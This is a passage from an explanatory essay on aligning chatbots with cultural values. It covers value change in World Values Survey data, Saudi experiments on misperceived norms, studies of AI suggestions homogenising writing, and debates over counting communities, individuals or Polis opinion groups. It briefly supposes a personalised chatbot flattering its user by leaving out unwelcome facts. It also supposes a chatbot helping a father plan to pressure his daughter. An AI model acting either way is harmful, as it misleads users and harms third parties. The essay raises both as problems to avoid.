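National data also have practical advantages. Representative surveys cover about 90 countries, whereas Zhang and colleagues collected preferences in five and Ali and colleagues in two. A developer can use a country average without asking users about their religion or income. National averages are crude, but they are enough to detect a large bias. If 21 models all give replies that fall in the same part of the cultural map, comparing those replies with national averages will show that they don't reflect the values of much of the world, though not which people in each country are left out.

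The approximation is worst for people who are unlike their compatriots, and neither Pothugunta and Lalor nor Agarwal and colleagues asked models to speak for such people in particular. The data to do so exist, since about one respondent in ten in the country-guessing test gave answers that looked as if they came from another country. Researchers could give a model such a person's country and a few of her answers, and test whether it predicts the rest from those answers or from the answers most common in her country.

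## Changing values and contact between groups

Researchers who compare a model with a country usually treat the country's survey answers as fixed. Survey teams have repeated some questions for four decades, so researchers can check how much the answers change.

### How fast values move

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected from 1981 to 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in every wave. One is about the qualities that people consider important in children. The share of Australian respondents who mentioned obedience fell from 39 per cent in the country's first survey to 18 per cent in its most recent one.

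The table gives more of their examples. The first two rows compare each country's first survey with its latest, and the rest cover about 2000 to about 2020. The scale for homosexuality goes from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| Question | Place | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience is important in children | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
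| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Responsibility is important in children | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| Responsibility is important in children | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

Canada's average on homosexuality moved by 0.25 between 2000 and 2020, more than the 0.20 that separated Canada from Hong Kong in 2000. In 2020, the Canadian figure from 2000 would therefore have described Hong Kong better than Canada.

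The assumption that a group's values are fixed is false for questions like these. But Jackson and Medvedev picked striking examples, and some answers changed much less, such as Canadians' answers about responsibility. Customs change too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of everyday behavior.

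### Are countries becoming more alike?

Many social theorists expected trade, industry and mass media to spread the values of Western democracies everywhere. To test this, Jackson and Medvedev put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave. With only Canada and Hong Kong included, this standard deviation would have risen from 0.10 to 0.15 for homosexuality.

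Countries drifted apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Differences grew most on the questions about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. The standard deviation rose by 141 per cent for homosexuality and by 42 per cent for obedience from the first wave to the last. This happened mainly because rich Western countries had moved away from the rest.

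Some of the 141 per cent may come from countries that joined the survey later, since few countries took part in the first wave. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated their overall test on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not grow significantly after that.

Divergence also changes how well a person's country predicts their values. If the standard deviation between countries rises by 141 per cent, the variance between them becomes almost six times as large. Had the variation within countries stayed the same, the share of variation that lies between countries would have risen from, say, 5 per cent to about 23 per cent. Estimates of this share therefore go out of date too. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which grew in some and shrank in others.

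They did find that countries whose people agree more with one another differ more from the rest of the world. Examples include Sweden and Norway, but also China and Ghana, where people agree on quite different things. South Africans and Indians disagree more among themselves, and their national averages are closer to everyone else's. This may be partly arithmetic, because people can't differ much on a scale with fixed ends if their average is near one end. Still, a country whose average is close to that of other countries may be divided internally.

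### What stable rankings rescue

Even so, countries have kept very stable positions relative to each other, as the World Values Survey's organisers point out. *Cultures and Persons*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis by Welzel that fits this pattern. Values that favour individual freedom rose in almost every nation he studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones, though he had to extrapolate for some nations and periods without data. If the countries that were already ahead move fastest, the order stays the same and the gaps widen, as happened with Canada and Hong Kong on homosexuality.

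Because country rankings are stable, a researcher with ten-year-old data can probably still say which of two countries far apart on the cultural map is more secular. But a stable ranking doesn't help a chatbot state what Canadians think, because that depends on the level of their values rather than their rank. Alignment scores also depend on the level. A model that rated homosexuality at 0.74 would have been 0.25 away from Canadians in 2000 and in perfect agreement with them in 2020, without any change in the model.

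Even the order of countries can reverse on single questions. Australians were initially more likely than Pakistanis to value obedience in children, but later became much less likely to. Hong Kong overtook Canada on responsibility. An old ranking of countries on a broad scale may therefore not hold for the single question about marriage that the woman asked a chatbot.

### Contact without convergence

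Groups can grow apart because they influence each other, so diverging values don't show that countries are separate. Jackson and Medvedev suggest, without direct evidence, that as some non-Western countries grew richer, they may have reaffirmed their own traditions to set themselves apart from the West. The Indian nationalists Narayan describes did something similar under British rule.

Neighbouring countries' values also became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev measured the link between geographical closeness and similar values after allowing for wealth, religion, inequality and political rights. On a scale roughly like a correlation, it rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Neighbours may be learning from one another, but trade and similar economic conditions could also make their values more alike without any imitation.

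Repeated surveys are therefore much better evidence against the idea that values are fixed than against the idea that cultures are separate. An experiment can help show whether people's choices respond to what others think.

### What Saudi men thought other men thought

People can be wrong about the values of their own group. If most members privately hold an opinion but believe that most others reject it, they may keep quiet, and their silence reinforces the mistaken belief. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

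Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it among married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017 they brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average a man knew 15 of the others. The experiment had four steps:

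1. Each man stated anonymously, on his phone, whether he agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home".
2. He guessed how many of the other men in the room had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.
3. The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session.
4. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs.

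Eighty-seven per cent of the men agreed with the statement, but their average guess was that 63 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters guessed too low. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them.

| Outcome | Men who had not seen the true figure | Men who had |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
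| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support, months later | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment is small enough to be due to chance, and the later results rely on what husbands reported. The increase in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low, as expected if the correction caused it, but the contrast with the other men was not statistically clear. Seeing the true figure reduced the men's error but did not remove it, and they later put their neighbours' support at only 57 per cent.

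Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether the men had simply said what they thought researchers wanted to hear. In a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82 per cent of those asked directly agreed with the statement about women. Half of the sample instead answered in a way that hid their individual opinions. Some of these men saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, while others did the same for a list that also included the statement. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who support the statement. It was 80 per cent, so the men had apparently been sincere.

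In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women told only about the job, 18 per cent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women whom the company first told about the 82 per cent.

Agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work commits a person to little. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also mostly underestimated support for women's work. Their answers followed a markedly different pattern when they were asked how a woman's job affects her family. So the finding about one statement may not apply to every opinion about working women.

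### Which Saudi values?

A developer who wants a chatbot to "reflect Saudi values" about women's work could mean what young married men privately thought (82 per cent in favour), what they believed other men thought (much less support), or what families did (only 4 per cent of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home). None of these figures measures the opinions of Saudi women.

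The source of the data may determine whether an AI reflects the apparent norm or private opinion before anyone has considered the choice. People who believe their opinion is unpopular are less likely to post it, so a chatbot that learns from public text may pick up the apparent norm. This is plausible, but Bursztyn and colleagues did not study chatbots. A developer who adjusts the model to match an anonymous survey will get closer to private opinion. Schwartz's idea of culture as a pressure on people fits the apparent norm better than private opinion, since people can feel pressure from opinions their neighbours don't hold.

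If a woman asks whether Saudi men think women should be allowed to work, the chatbot should give the private figure. If she asks what the neighbours will say, it should give both the private figure and the apparent norm and explain that they differ, because a man who wrongly thinks his friends disapprove may voice disapproval that he doesn't feel. Giving only the apparent norm would be the worst choice, because it would repeat the error that discouraged some couples from looking for work for the wife.

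The woman who asked about marriage has the same problem. When the chatbot tells her that "people in your country think a daughter should follow her parents' wishes", it could be describing what people believe or what they say in front of their relatives. In another survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives had quite accurate beliefs about other men's opinions, while men who rarely did had very inaccurate ones. She might learn more about what people believe by talking to her cousins than by asking the chatbot.

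### Old answers

Much AI research relies on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, for which national teams interviewed people between 2017 and 2022. Americans answered the question about making one's parents proud in 2017 and Czechs in 2022, so in late 2026 their answers are nine and four years old. Any difference between them could therefore reflect the five years between the surveys as well as the countries themselves.

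How much this matters depends on the question. If Canadians' views on homosexuality kept changing after 2020 at the same pace as from 2000 to 2020, an average from 2020 would be about 0.075 too low in 2026, which is more than a third of the distance between Canada and Hong Kong in 2000. By contrast, Saudi men's support for women working barely changed for years. The Arab Barometer found 79 per cent of men aged 18 to 35 in favour in 2010–2011, and a different survey found 82 per cent of young married men in favour in 2018.

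Survey data may become outdated at different rates, so a developer can check how quickly the answers to a question changed in earlier waves. The developer can also have the chatbot date any figure it quotes, as in "In 2017, 80 per cent of Americans agreed", because an undated claim such as "Americans agree" may stop being true.

### When AI is one of the influences

So far the model has been an observer, accurate or not. But a chatbot that tells millions of people what their group believes could also change what they believe, much as the researchers' chart did in Riyadh. The worry is about a loop:

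1. A model states that members of a group hold some value.
2. Members who read this revise their idea of what the others think, and outsiders revise what they expect of members.
3. Some members speak, write or act accordingly.
4. Surveys and online text record what they said and did.
5. Developers use those records to train or test the next model.

Pothugunta and Lalor's tests are relevant to the first step because they showed that models exaggerated how far people in a country agree about religion and corruption. The Saudi experiments are good evidence that the second and third steps can happen, because learning a single figure about other people's opinions changed what men believed and what some couples did. But the figure was true and came from researchers or an employer, so the experiments can't show whether people would believe a chatbot, or whether a false claim would work as well.

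Other experiments study how people write with AI help instead of studying statements about values. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for leave. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

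With the AI's suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike, rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country. For the emails to the boss, it was right 83 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI help and 60 per cent when they wrote with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

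The evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. Three of the 36 Indians who received suggestions called sushi their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who didn't. The share who chose Christmas hardly differed between the two groups. The researchers also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations, although the texts came from 118 people. This makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is.

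Non-Western models could also have this effect. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two they could edit AI drafts, one blunt and one indirect and apologetic. Without AI, the Japanese used more apologies, polite requests and similar markers than the Americans. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed with the AI drafts.

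| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people kept most of the draft. On average, at least 85 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, whichever draft people were given. Someone who submits most of a draft ends up with its style, and the change is bound to be larger if her own style was further from it. The researchers also picked drafts that contrasted strongly. The mismatch might be milder in practice, since the models they tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese. The experiment does establish that people will send their boss an email in a style that isn't theirs. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients may gradually adjust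 their own norms to such emails, but they didn't measure this.

Only one of these experiments measured values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice about real dilemmas. In one, a stepfather wanted his 18-year-old stepson to study law for the family's reputation, but the stepson wanted to be a personal trainer. Before writing about their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

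After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal values, mainly achievement and power, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values had become more alike, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest convergence.

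A temporary shift could still matter to someone who decides about her marriage straight after the conversation, but it is weak evidence that chatbots change a group's lasting values. People who consult one every day may be pushed in the same direction so often that the change lasts, though a half-hour session can't test that. All the participants were American, so the experiment also can't show whether a chatbot would push people elsewhere in the same direction.

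The last two steps of the loop remain conjecture, because none of these experiments followed AI-influenced writing or opinions into a survey or training set and then into another model. Orlowski and colleagues give a reason to worry about those steps. They argue that developers who gather cultural data without first saying what they want a model to match leave the model to define what counts as culturally aligned.

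If the loop did operate, it could look like progress on the usual tests. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point question and a country's average is 3. Ten years later, partly because people have been reading the model's replies, the average is 3.5. The gap has halved and the alignment score has risen, although the developers have not changed the model.

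## Communities, individuals or opinion clusters: whose values to count

Even with current and accurate data, a developer has to decide whose values a chatbot should reflect. These could be the values of the user's cultural community, the user herself, or people whose opinions resemble hers. Some researchers would instead have the chatbot follow the norms of the situation, whoever is asking.

In the first of the two invented countries from earlier, answer A, "decide for yourself", beats answer B, "follow your parents' wishes", by 90 to 10. In the second, A loses by 30 to 70. Suppose the woman who asked about marriage lives in the second country and, unlike most of her community, prefers A.

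### The community as a first estimate

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, defend the use of cultural communities while granting that these are "neither static nor internally homogeneous". They argue that a model should treat information about a community as an estimate to revise. This estimate is most useful when the model has little information about the user, and it should not override values the user expresses.

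Their practical argument is that personalisation takes a lot of data about each user, and a new user hasn't supplied any. They also argue that a person's own preferences can't settle how she should act towards others, because that depends partly on what those people expect of her. The woman may want to choose her own husband, but she also has to think about how her parents will react.

The revision could work by updating odds. In the second country, the odds that a person prefers A are 3 to 7. Suppose the woman mentions that she once moved to another city against her parents' advice. If people who prefer A are four times as likely to mention such a thing as people who prefer B, the odds become 12 to 7, or a 63 per cent chance that she prefers A, so the chatbot should switch from B to A.

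The next table supposes that every user drops one hint like this, which points to her real preference 80 per cent of the time.

| What the chatbot goes by | Poorly served in the first country | Poorly served in the second country | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Hint only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Country and hint | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Using both gives the best result overall, which is the strongest argument for keeping the community in the calculation. But it does nothing for dissenters in the first country. A hint towards B lowers the odds on A there from 9:1 to 9:4, so the chatbot still gives everyone A. Using the hint alone would have served 80 per cent of those dissenters correctly. The closer a community is to unanimity, the more evidence a dissenter has to supply before the chatbot gives her the right answer.

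Yao and colleagues can reply that an outright statement should count for far more than a hint. That protects a user who says what she wants, but it protects her less if she is asking for advice because she hasn't made up her mind.

To find out what a community estimate should rest on, the researchers built a data set called Re³Culture with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They looked for people with long experience of the community, judging by nationality, residence, language, family background and how people described themselves. They then recruited across ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. Each participant did the following:

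1. Fill in general questionnaires, including one on Schwartz's ten values.
2. Choose a topic, such as family, and rank three to five principles about how people should behave.
3. Choose a question on that topic that seemed realistic, important in their culture, and likely to get a different answer elsewhere.
4. Rank the values that mattered for the question, and write an answer.

Participants gave their own views and, separately, the views they thought their community held.

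On Schwartz's questionnaire, the gap between demographic groups in the same country (0.306 on the researchers' measure) was nearly as large as the gap between countries (0.354). Small groups always differ a little by chance, but a sample from one demographic group also represented the whole community less accurately than a random sample of its members. An estimate based only on young city-dwellers, for example, could therefore lead a chatbot to misrepresent everyone else's values.

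People's questionnaire answers barely predicted which values they put first in a concrete situation. When a participant ranked one value above another for a particular question, the questionnaire predicted that order about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some of this failure may come from the method, because a language model had to translate the values people named into Schwartz's ten. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using a national profile of abstract values to give advice about a marriage.

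Yao and colleagues also had language models play members of the four communities. In nearly every case, the models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to the participants' own values. This supports the suspicion, raised by the Saudi experiments, that a chatbot may pick up the apparent norm instead of private opinion. A first estimate should therefore come from people rather than from a model's simulation of them.

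The written answers probably exaggerate how much culture matters for everyday requests, because participants chose questions on which they expected cultures to differ.

### The individual

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) object to sorting people into groups in advance. They would instead use what each person has said to infer that person's other values.

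To test whether models can do this, the researchers converted the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, a model read between 50 and 200 of the person's statements and then guessed which statements that person had chosen on 39 other questions. The results below are for a simpler version of the task, which merges answers that lean the same way.

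| Basis for the guess | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the respondents most similar to the person | 73.7% |
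| A small Llama model trained on the survey, knowing 200 answers | 74.7% |

None of the ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested without special training predicted a person's answers better than always guessing the most common answer worldwide. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Adding demographic facts to a person's answers helped GPT-4o only marginally. Information about how other people's answers go together helped more. The trained model had learned this information, and the comparison with similar respondents used it directly. The best method was still wrong about one answer in four when given 200 of the person's other answers.

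The worldwide majority is also a weak baseline. Countries differ on many of these questions, so the majority answer in a person's own country would probably have been a stronger one. The figures therefore don't show how much a person's answers add to what could be predicted from where she lives.

A record of 200 survey answers is awkward to give a chatbot, so Sorensen developed a shorter form called a value profile. A language model writes the profile from some of a person's judgments, describing the values that could have led to them. The profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the judgments. Because a profile is ordinary text, the person can read and correct it. Sorensen's later system for predicting individuals' judgments outperformed earlier ones.

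The best argument for going by the individual is that it serves dissenters too. If everyone in the two countries told the chatbot which answer they preferred, and it gave them that answer, nobody would be poorly served. The woman would get the answer she preferred even though 70 per cent of her compatriots disagreed with her.

But personalising the chatbot requires intimate information about her. The survey covers religion, ethics and politics, and Jiang and colleagues warn that people who see a personalised model as human may disclose even more. For a woman who rejects her community's rules, a written profile of her values could be dangerous if a relative found it. The chatbot can reduce this risk by asking only what is necessary. One direct question about marriage is likely to be more useful than 200 answers about other things, and the chatbot doesn't have to store the reply.

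An AI could avoid such questions by learning from which replies a user likes, but those choices are a poor guide to her values. Yao and colleagues looked at earlier conversations about values or controversial subjects, in which people had chosen between models' replies and explained why. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. People may not always mention values that influenced them. Still, a system that learned from such choices could easily misread a taste for short, clear replies as a moral outlook.

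A personalised chatbot may also flatter its user. If it learns that the woman values independence, it could give her only the arguments for choosing alone and never mention that she might lose her parents' financial help. A defender of personalisation can answer that the chatbot can respect her values without agreeing with her conclusions. Her values should affect how much weight it gives to each consideration, while the facts stay the same for everyone. That is a good answer in principle, but a developer who measures success by how much users like the replies will train the chatbot to agree with them and leave out unwelcome facts.

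Personalisation cannot settle a decision that has to apply to many people. If a company must choose a single rule for how its chatbot talks about marriage, perfect knowledge of each user's values would show exactly how much users disagree, but not which rule to choose.

### Groups found in people's opinions

Polis is free software for large public consultations. The vTaiwan project used it to ask the public how Taiwan should regulate Uber, and Anthropic used it with about a thousand American adults to draft principles for a language model. It sorts people by their opinions, without using their nationality or religion. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains the main calculations, which are steps 3 to 5 here:

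1. The organiser writes some opening statements, such as "Parents should meet a suitor before an engagement".
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of their own.
3. The software fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
4. It uses principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map, to give each participant a position in two dimensions.
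5. It divides the participants into groups so that the squared distances between people and the centre of their group are as small as possible in total.
6. It picks out statements that people in every group tend to support.

Polis calls the last result "group-informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines it as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. A simple way to score this is to multiply the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group has 60 members and another has 40.

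| Statement | Approval in the group of 60 | Approval in the group of 40 | Approval overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.095 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A majority vote would narrowly favour X, but Y scores almost four times as high on support across groups.

Grouping by opinion puts people whose view is unpopular in their own country together with others who share it. If the two invented countries took part in one consultation, everyone who preferred A could end up in the same group, with three-quarters of its members from the first country and a quarter from the second. The woman would then no longer be an exception in her community. There is also some evidence that such groups help predict people's views. Jiang and colleagues predicted people's answers much better from similar respondents than from the worldwide majority, and Sorensen found that groups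 built from value profiles predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups.

But the groups depend on which statements people vote on. Suppose people's views on marriage are unrelated to their views on tax. If ten statements are about marriage and two are about tax, people on opposite sides over marriage will differ on ten votes, so a division into two groups will follow views on marriage. If ten are about tax and two are about marriage, the division will follow views on tax, and about half of the woman's group will disagree with her about marriage, even though nobody's views have changed.

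In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied the records of 119 Polis consultations and found several ways that organisers and software shape the result. Organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements. Participants disagreed with these more often than with other participants' statements (29 per cent of votes, compared with 17 per cent), so the organisers' statements may do more to separate people than their number suggests. In about half of the consultations, a new statement appeared only if a moderator approved it.

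Participants also see only some of the statements. The typical consultation had 128, and people cast about 33 votes each. The software decides what to show them by a formula that includes the square of this term:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

After ten votes, a statement that everyone agrees with scores 11/12 and one that everyone disagrees with scores 1/12. If the two statements are otherwise equal, the popular one gets 121 (11²) times the weight. A statement that a few early voters dislike may then hardly appear again. Polis has worked this way since 2018, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a programming error gave all statements the same chance of being shown.

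The software also partly determines the number of groups, because it allows only two to five. Even people who broadly agree will therefore look divided, whereas the cultural consensus calculation could overlook a split. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation found five opinion groups, the maximum. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 consultations and got the published number in only 70. One reason is that Polis starts each calculation from its previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, and advises organisers to analyse the data themselves once voting ends.

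Grossi's objections are more about fairness. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. If most voters agreed with a statement about obeying parents, Polis will treat the woman as leaning towards agreement even if she never saw it. Grossi also notes that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people will be far from the centre of the group the software assigns them to. An opinion group can therefore represent a person with an unusual combination of views as badly as a nation can.

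Requiring support across groups also has drawbacks. Neither A nor B would score well in the joint consultation, because each would lack support in one group. A statement such as "talk to your parents, then decide" might do better, but it doesn't settle what happens if she and her parents still disagree. And if the software multiplies the groups' approval rates, a group of any size can block a statement that everyone else wants.

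An alternative is to publish a selection of statements that represents each side in proportion to its size. In one method that Grossi describes, each participant adds 1 point to a selection's score for the first statement in it that she supports, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. In the joint consultation, 60 people in 100 favour A and 40 favour B. If everyone supports all the statements on their own side and none on the other, selections of five statements score as follows.

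| Statements for A | Statements for B | Points per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 163 |

The best selection has three statements for A and two for B, in proportion to their support. In the second country alone, the same method would give A one place in five, so a chatbot that used the list would at least mention the woman's view. The method needs no groups because it works directly from what each person supports, but it still depends on which statements people could vote on.

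### The norms of the situation

The same person can want different things from a chatbot at different times. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues start from this point in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service one. Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should do what is appropriate in their context instead of trying to match the values of some person or group.

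Leibo and colleagues have a theory of where standards of appropriateness come from. In their theory, sanctioning means showing approval or disapproval of what others do. A behaviour is a norm when strangers across a community customarily approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Some norms are explicit rules, including laws. Others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues think that people mostly follow norms by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text. A model has already learned many such patterns, so a developer can tell it to behave as a human caretaker would, and it will throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone.

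The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require agreement about values. Leibo and colleagues would ask "how can we live together?" They say that societies work even though their members want different things, because societies have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including shared norms. They worry that aligning AI with values may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others.

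On this view, what the chatbot should say in either country doesn't depend on what share of people prefer A or B. In a counselling service, it might help the woman think through her choice, because people expect that of a counsellor. An assistant at a wedding-planning company would book the hall without commenting on the groom. One in a school might explain both customs. The woman would be treated the same as anyone else in that setting, whether or not she agreed with the majority.

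Re³Culture contains some evidence that people's value priorities depend heavily on the situation. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). Priorities also varied more between topics within one culture than between cultures on the same topic. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, because the researchers offered participants a different list of values for each question.

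The difficulty is that the same situation can have different norms in different places. People in the second country may expect a counsellor to take the parents' side. If the chatbot follows that norm when acting as a counsellor, it again reflects the majority's values, and the woman is no better off than if it had followed a national average. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour. Saudi men's mistaken beliefs about one another's views on women working may have had that effect.

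Leibo and colleagues can point out that norms change, though they think changing what is appropriate among strangers takes people acting together, not one person alone. This is little help to someone who has to answer a suitor next week. A better reply uses their distinction between strangers and family or friends. Friends may take turns paying for dinner because of what they have done before, and one person's actions can change the arrangement. If a chatbot remembers its conversations with the woman, its relationship with her might be more like a friendship. The chatbot could then appropriately start from her views, even in a community where strangers would not.

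### Private advice and shared rules

When the woman asks for advice in private, the chatbot can answer her differently than it answers her neighbour. A mistake affects mainly her, and she can correct it. For private advice, her own stated view should therefore come first. Where she hasn't stated a view, the chatbot can rely on what it knows about her community, and it can also use that knowledge to tell her what reactions to expect. Counselling norms give it a reason to ask what she wants before it suggests anything.

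A company also has to make rules that apply to everyone, such as rules on whether its chatbot may urge an adult to defy her parents, or what the chatbot does when a user seems to be in danger. The company can't give each person the version of these rules she prefers, so it needs to know how much support a rule has and whether that support comes from people on different sides of the main divisions.

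An experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SPICA*, suggests that the best method can depend on whether the aim is to match one group's preferences or everyone's combined preferences. They steered models by showing them examples of good and bad replies. The standard method picks examples that resemble the user's question. SPICA also favours examples on which members of the user's demographic group agree with one another and clearly prefer some replies to others. The experiment used ratings from 544 people in four demographic groups, and 80 people judged the final replies. SPICA raised a group's ratings by up to 0.16 points on a five-point scale compared with the standard method, which led some groups to like the replies less than those of the original model. The standard method, which ignores groups, worked well for matching everyone's combined preferences. The gains from SPICA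 were small, and the experiment compared only demographic groups, so it can't show whether individuals or opinion groups would have been a better basis for choosing examples.

People's views about marriage may also be the wrong thing to count when choosing a shared rule. Someone who thinks daughters should follow their parents' wishes may not want a company's software to press that view on other people's daughters. The 70 per cent in the second country who prefer B have said which answer they like, but not which rule they would accept. A developer could instead ask people in both countries whether they would accept a rule such as "explain both views, don't tell the user whom to obey, and say where she can get help if someone threatens her". If 80 per cent of those who prefer A and 70 per cent of those who prefer B accepted it, the rule would have 76 per cent support overall, more than either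 answer has. Polis is well suited to finding such a rule if somebody proposes it and the software shows it to enough people.

But wide support doesn't make a rule right. Both groups might reject the part about threats, but a woman facing a forced marriage would still need it. A developer who thinks everyone is entitled to such protection has a reason to keep it regardless of the vote.

A request can be a private matter when one person makes it but not when another does. Suppose the woman's father asks the same chatbot how to make her accept the man he has chosen. A chatbot that followed only its user's values would help him plan how to pressure her, and one that followed the majority's values in his country might do the same. The chatbot can help him explain to her why he likes the man. But a shared rule should stop it from helping him threaten her, because she has to live with the result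 and isn't in the conversation to object.

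## Who may speak for a group

Even with a perfect survey, a developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should tell the woman who asked about marriage. Training a model on human examples doesn't avoid the decision either, as Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Somebody has to make the moral choices of whose examples the system learns from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

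Asking people who should decide does not settle the matter, because a developer must still choose how to count their answers. Suppose 90 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in a country say that family elders should choose women's husbands. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 60 per cent of people support the elders, so a developer who counts everyone will defer to the elders. A developer who thinks that women must agree to any authority over women will not, because 70 per cent of women object. The survey can't show which way of counting is right, and asking people how to count raises the same problem again.

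Knowing what someone wants is also different from being entitled to speak for her. An estate agent may correctly predict that a client would accept an offer for her house, but he can't accept it unless she has authorised him. Likewise, a pollster could describe a group perfectly without having any authority over it. An elder or a minister could have that authority and still describe the group badly.

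### Who counts as a Santa Claran

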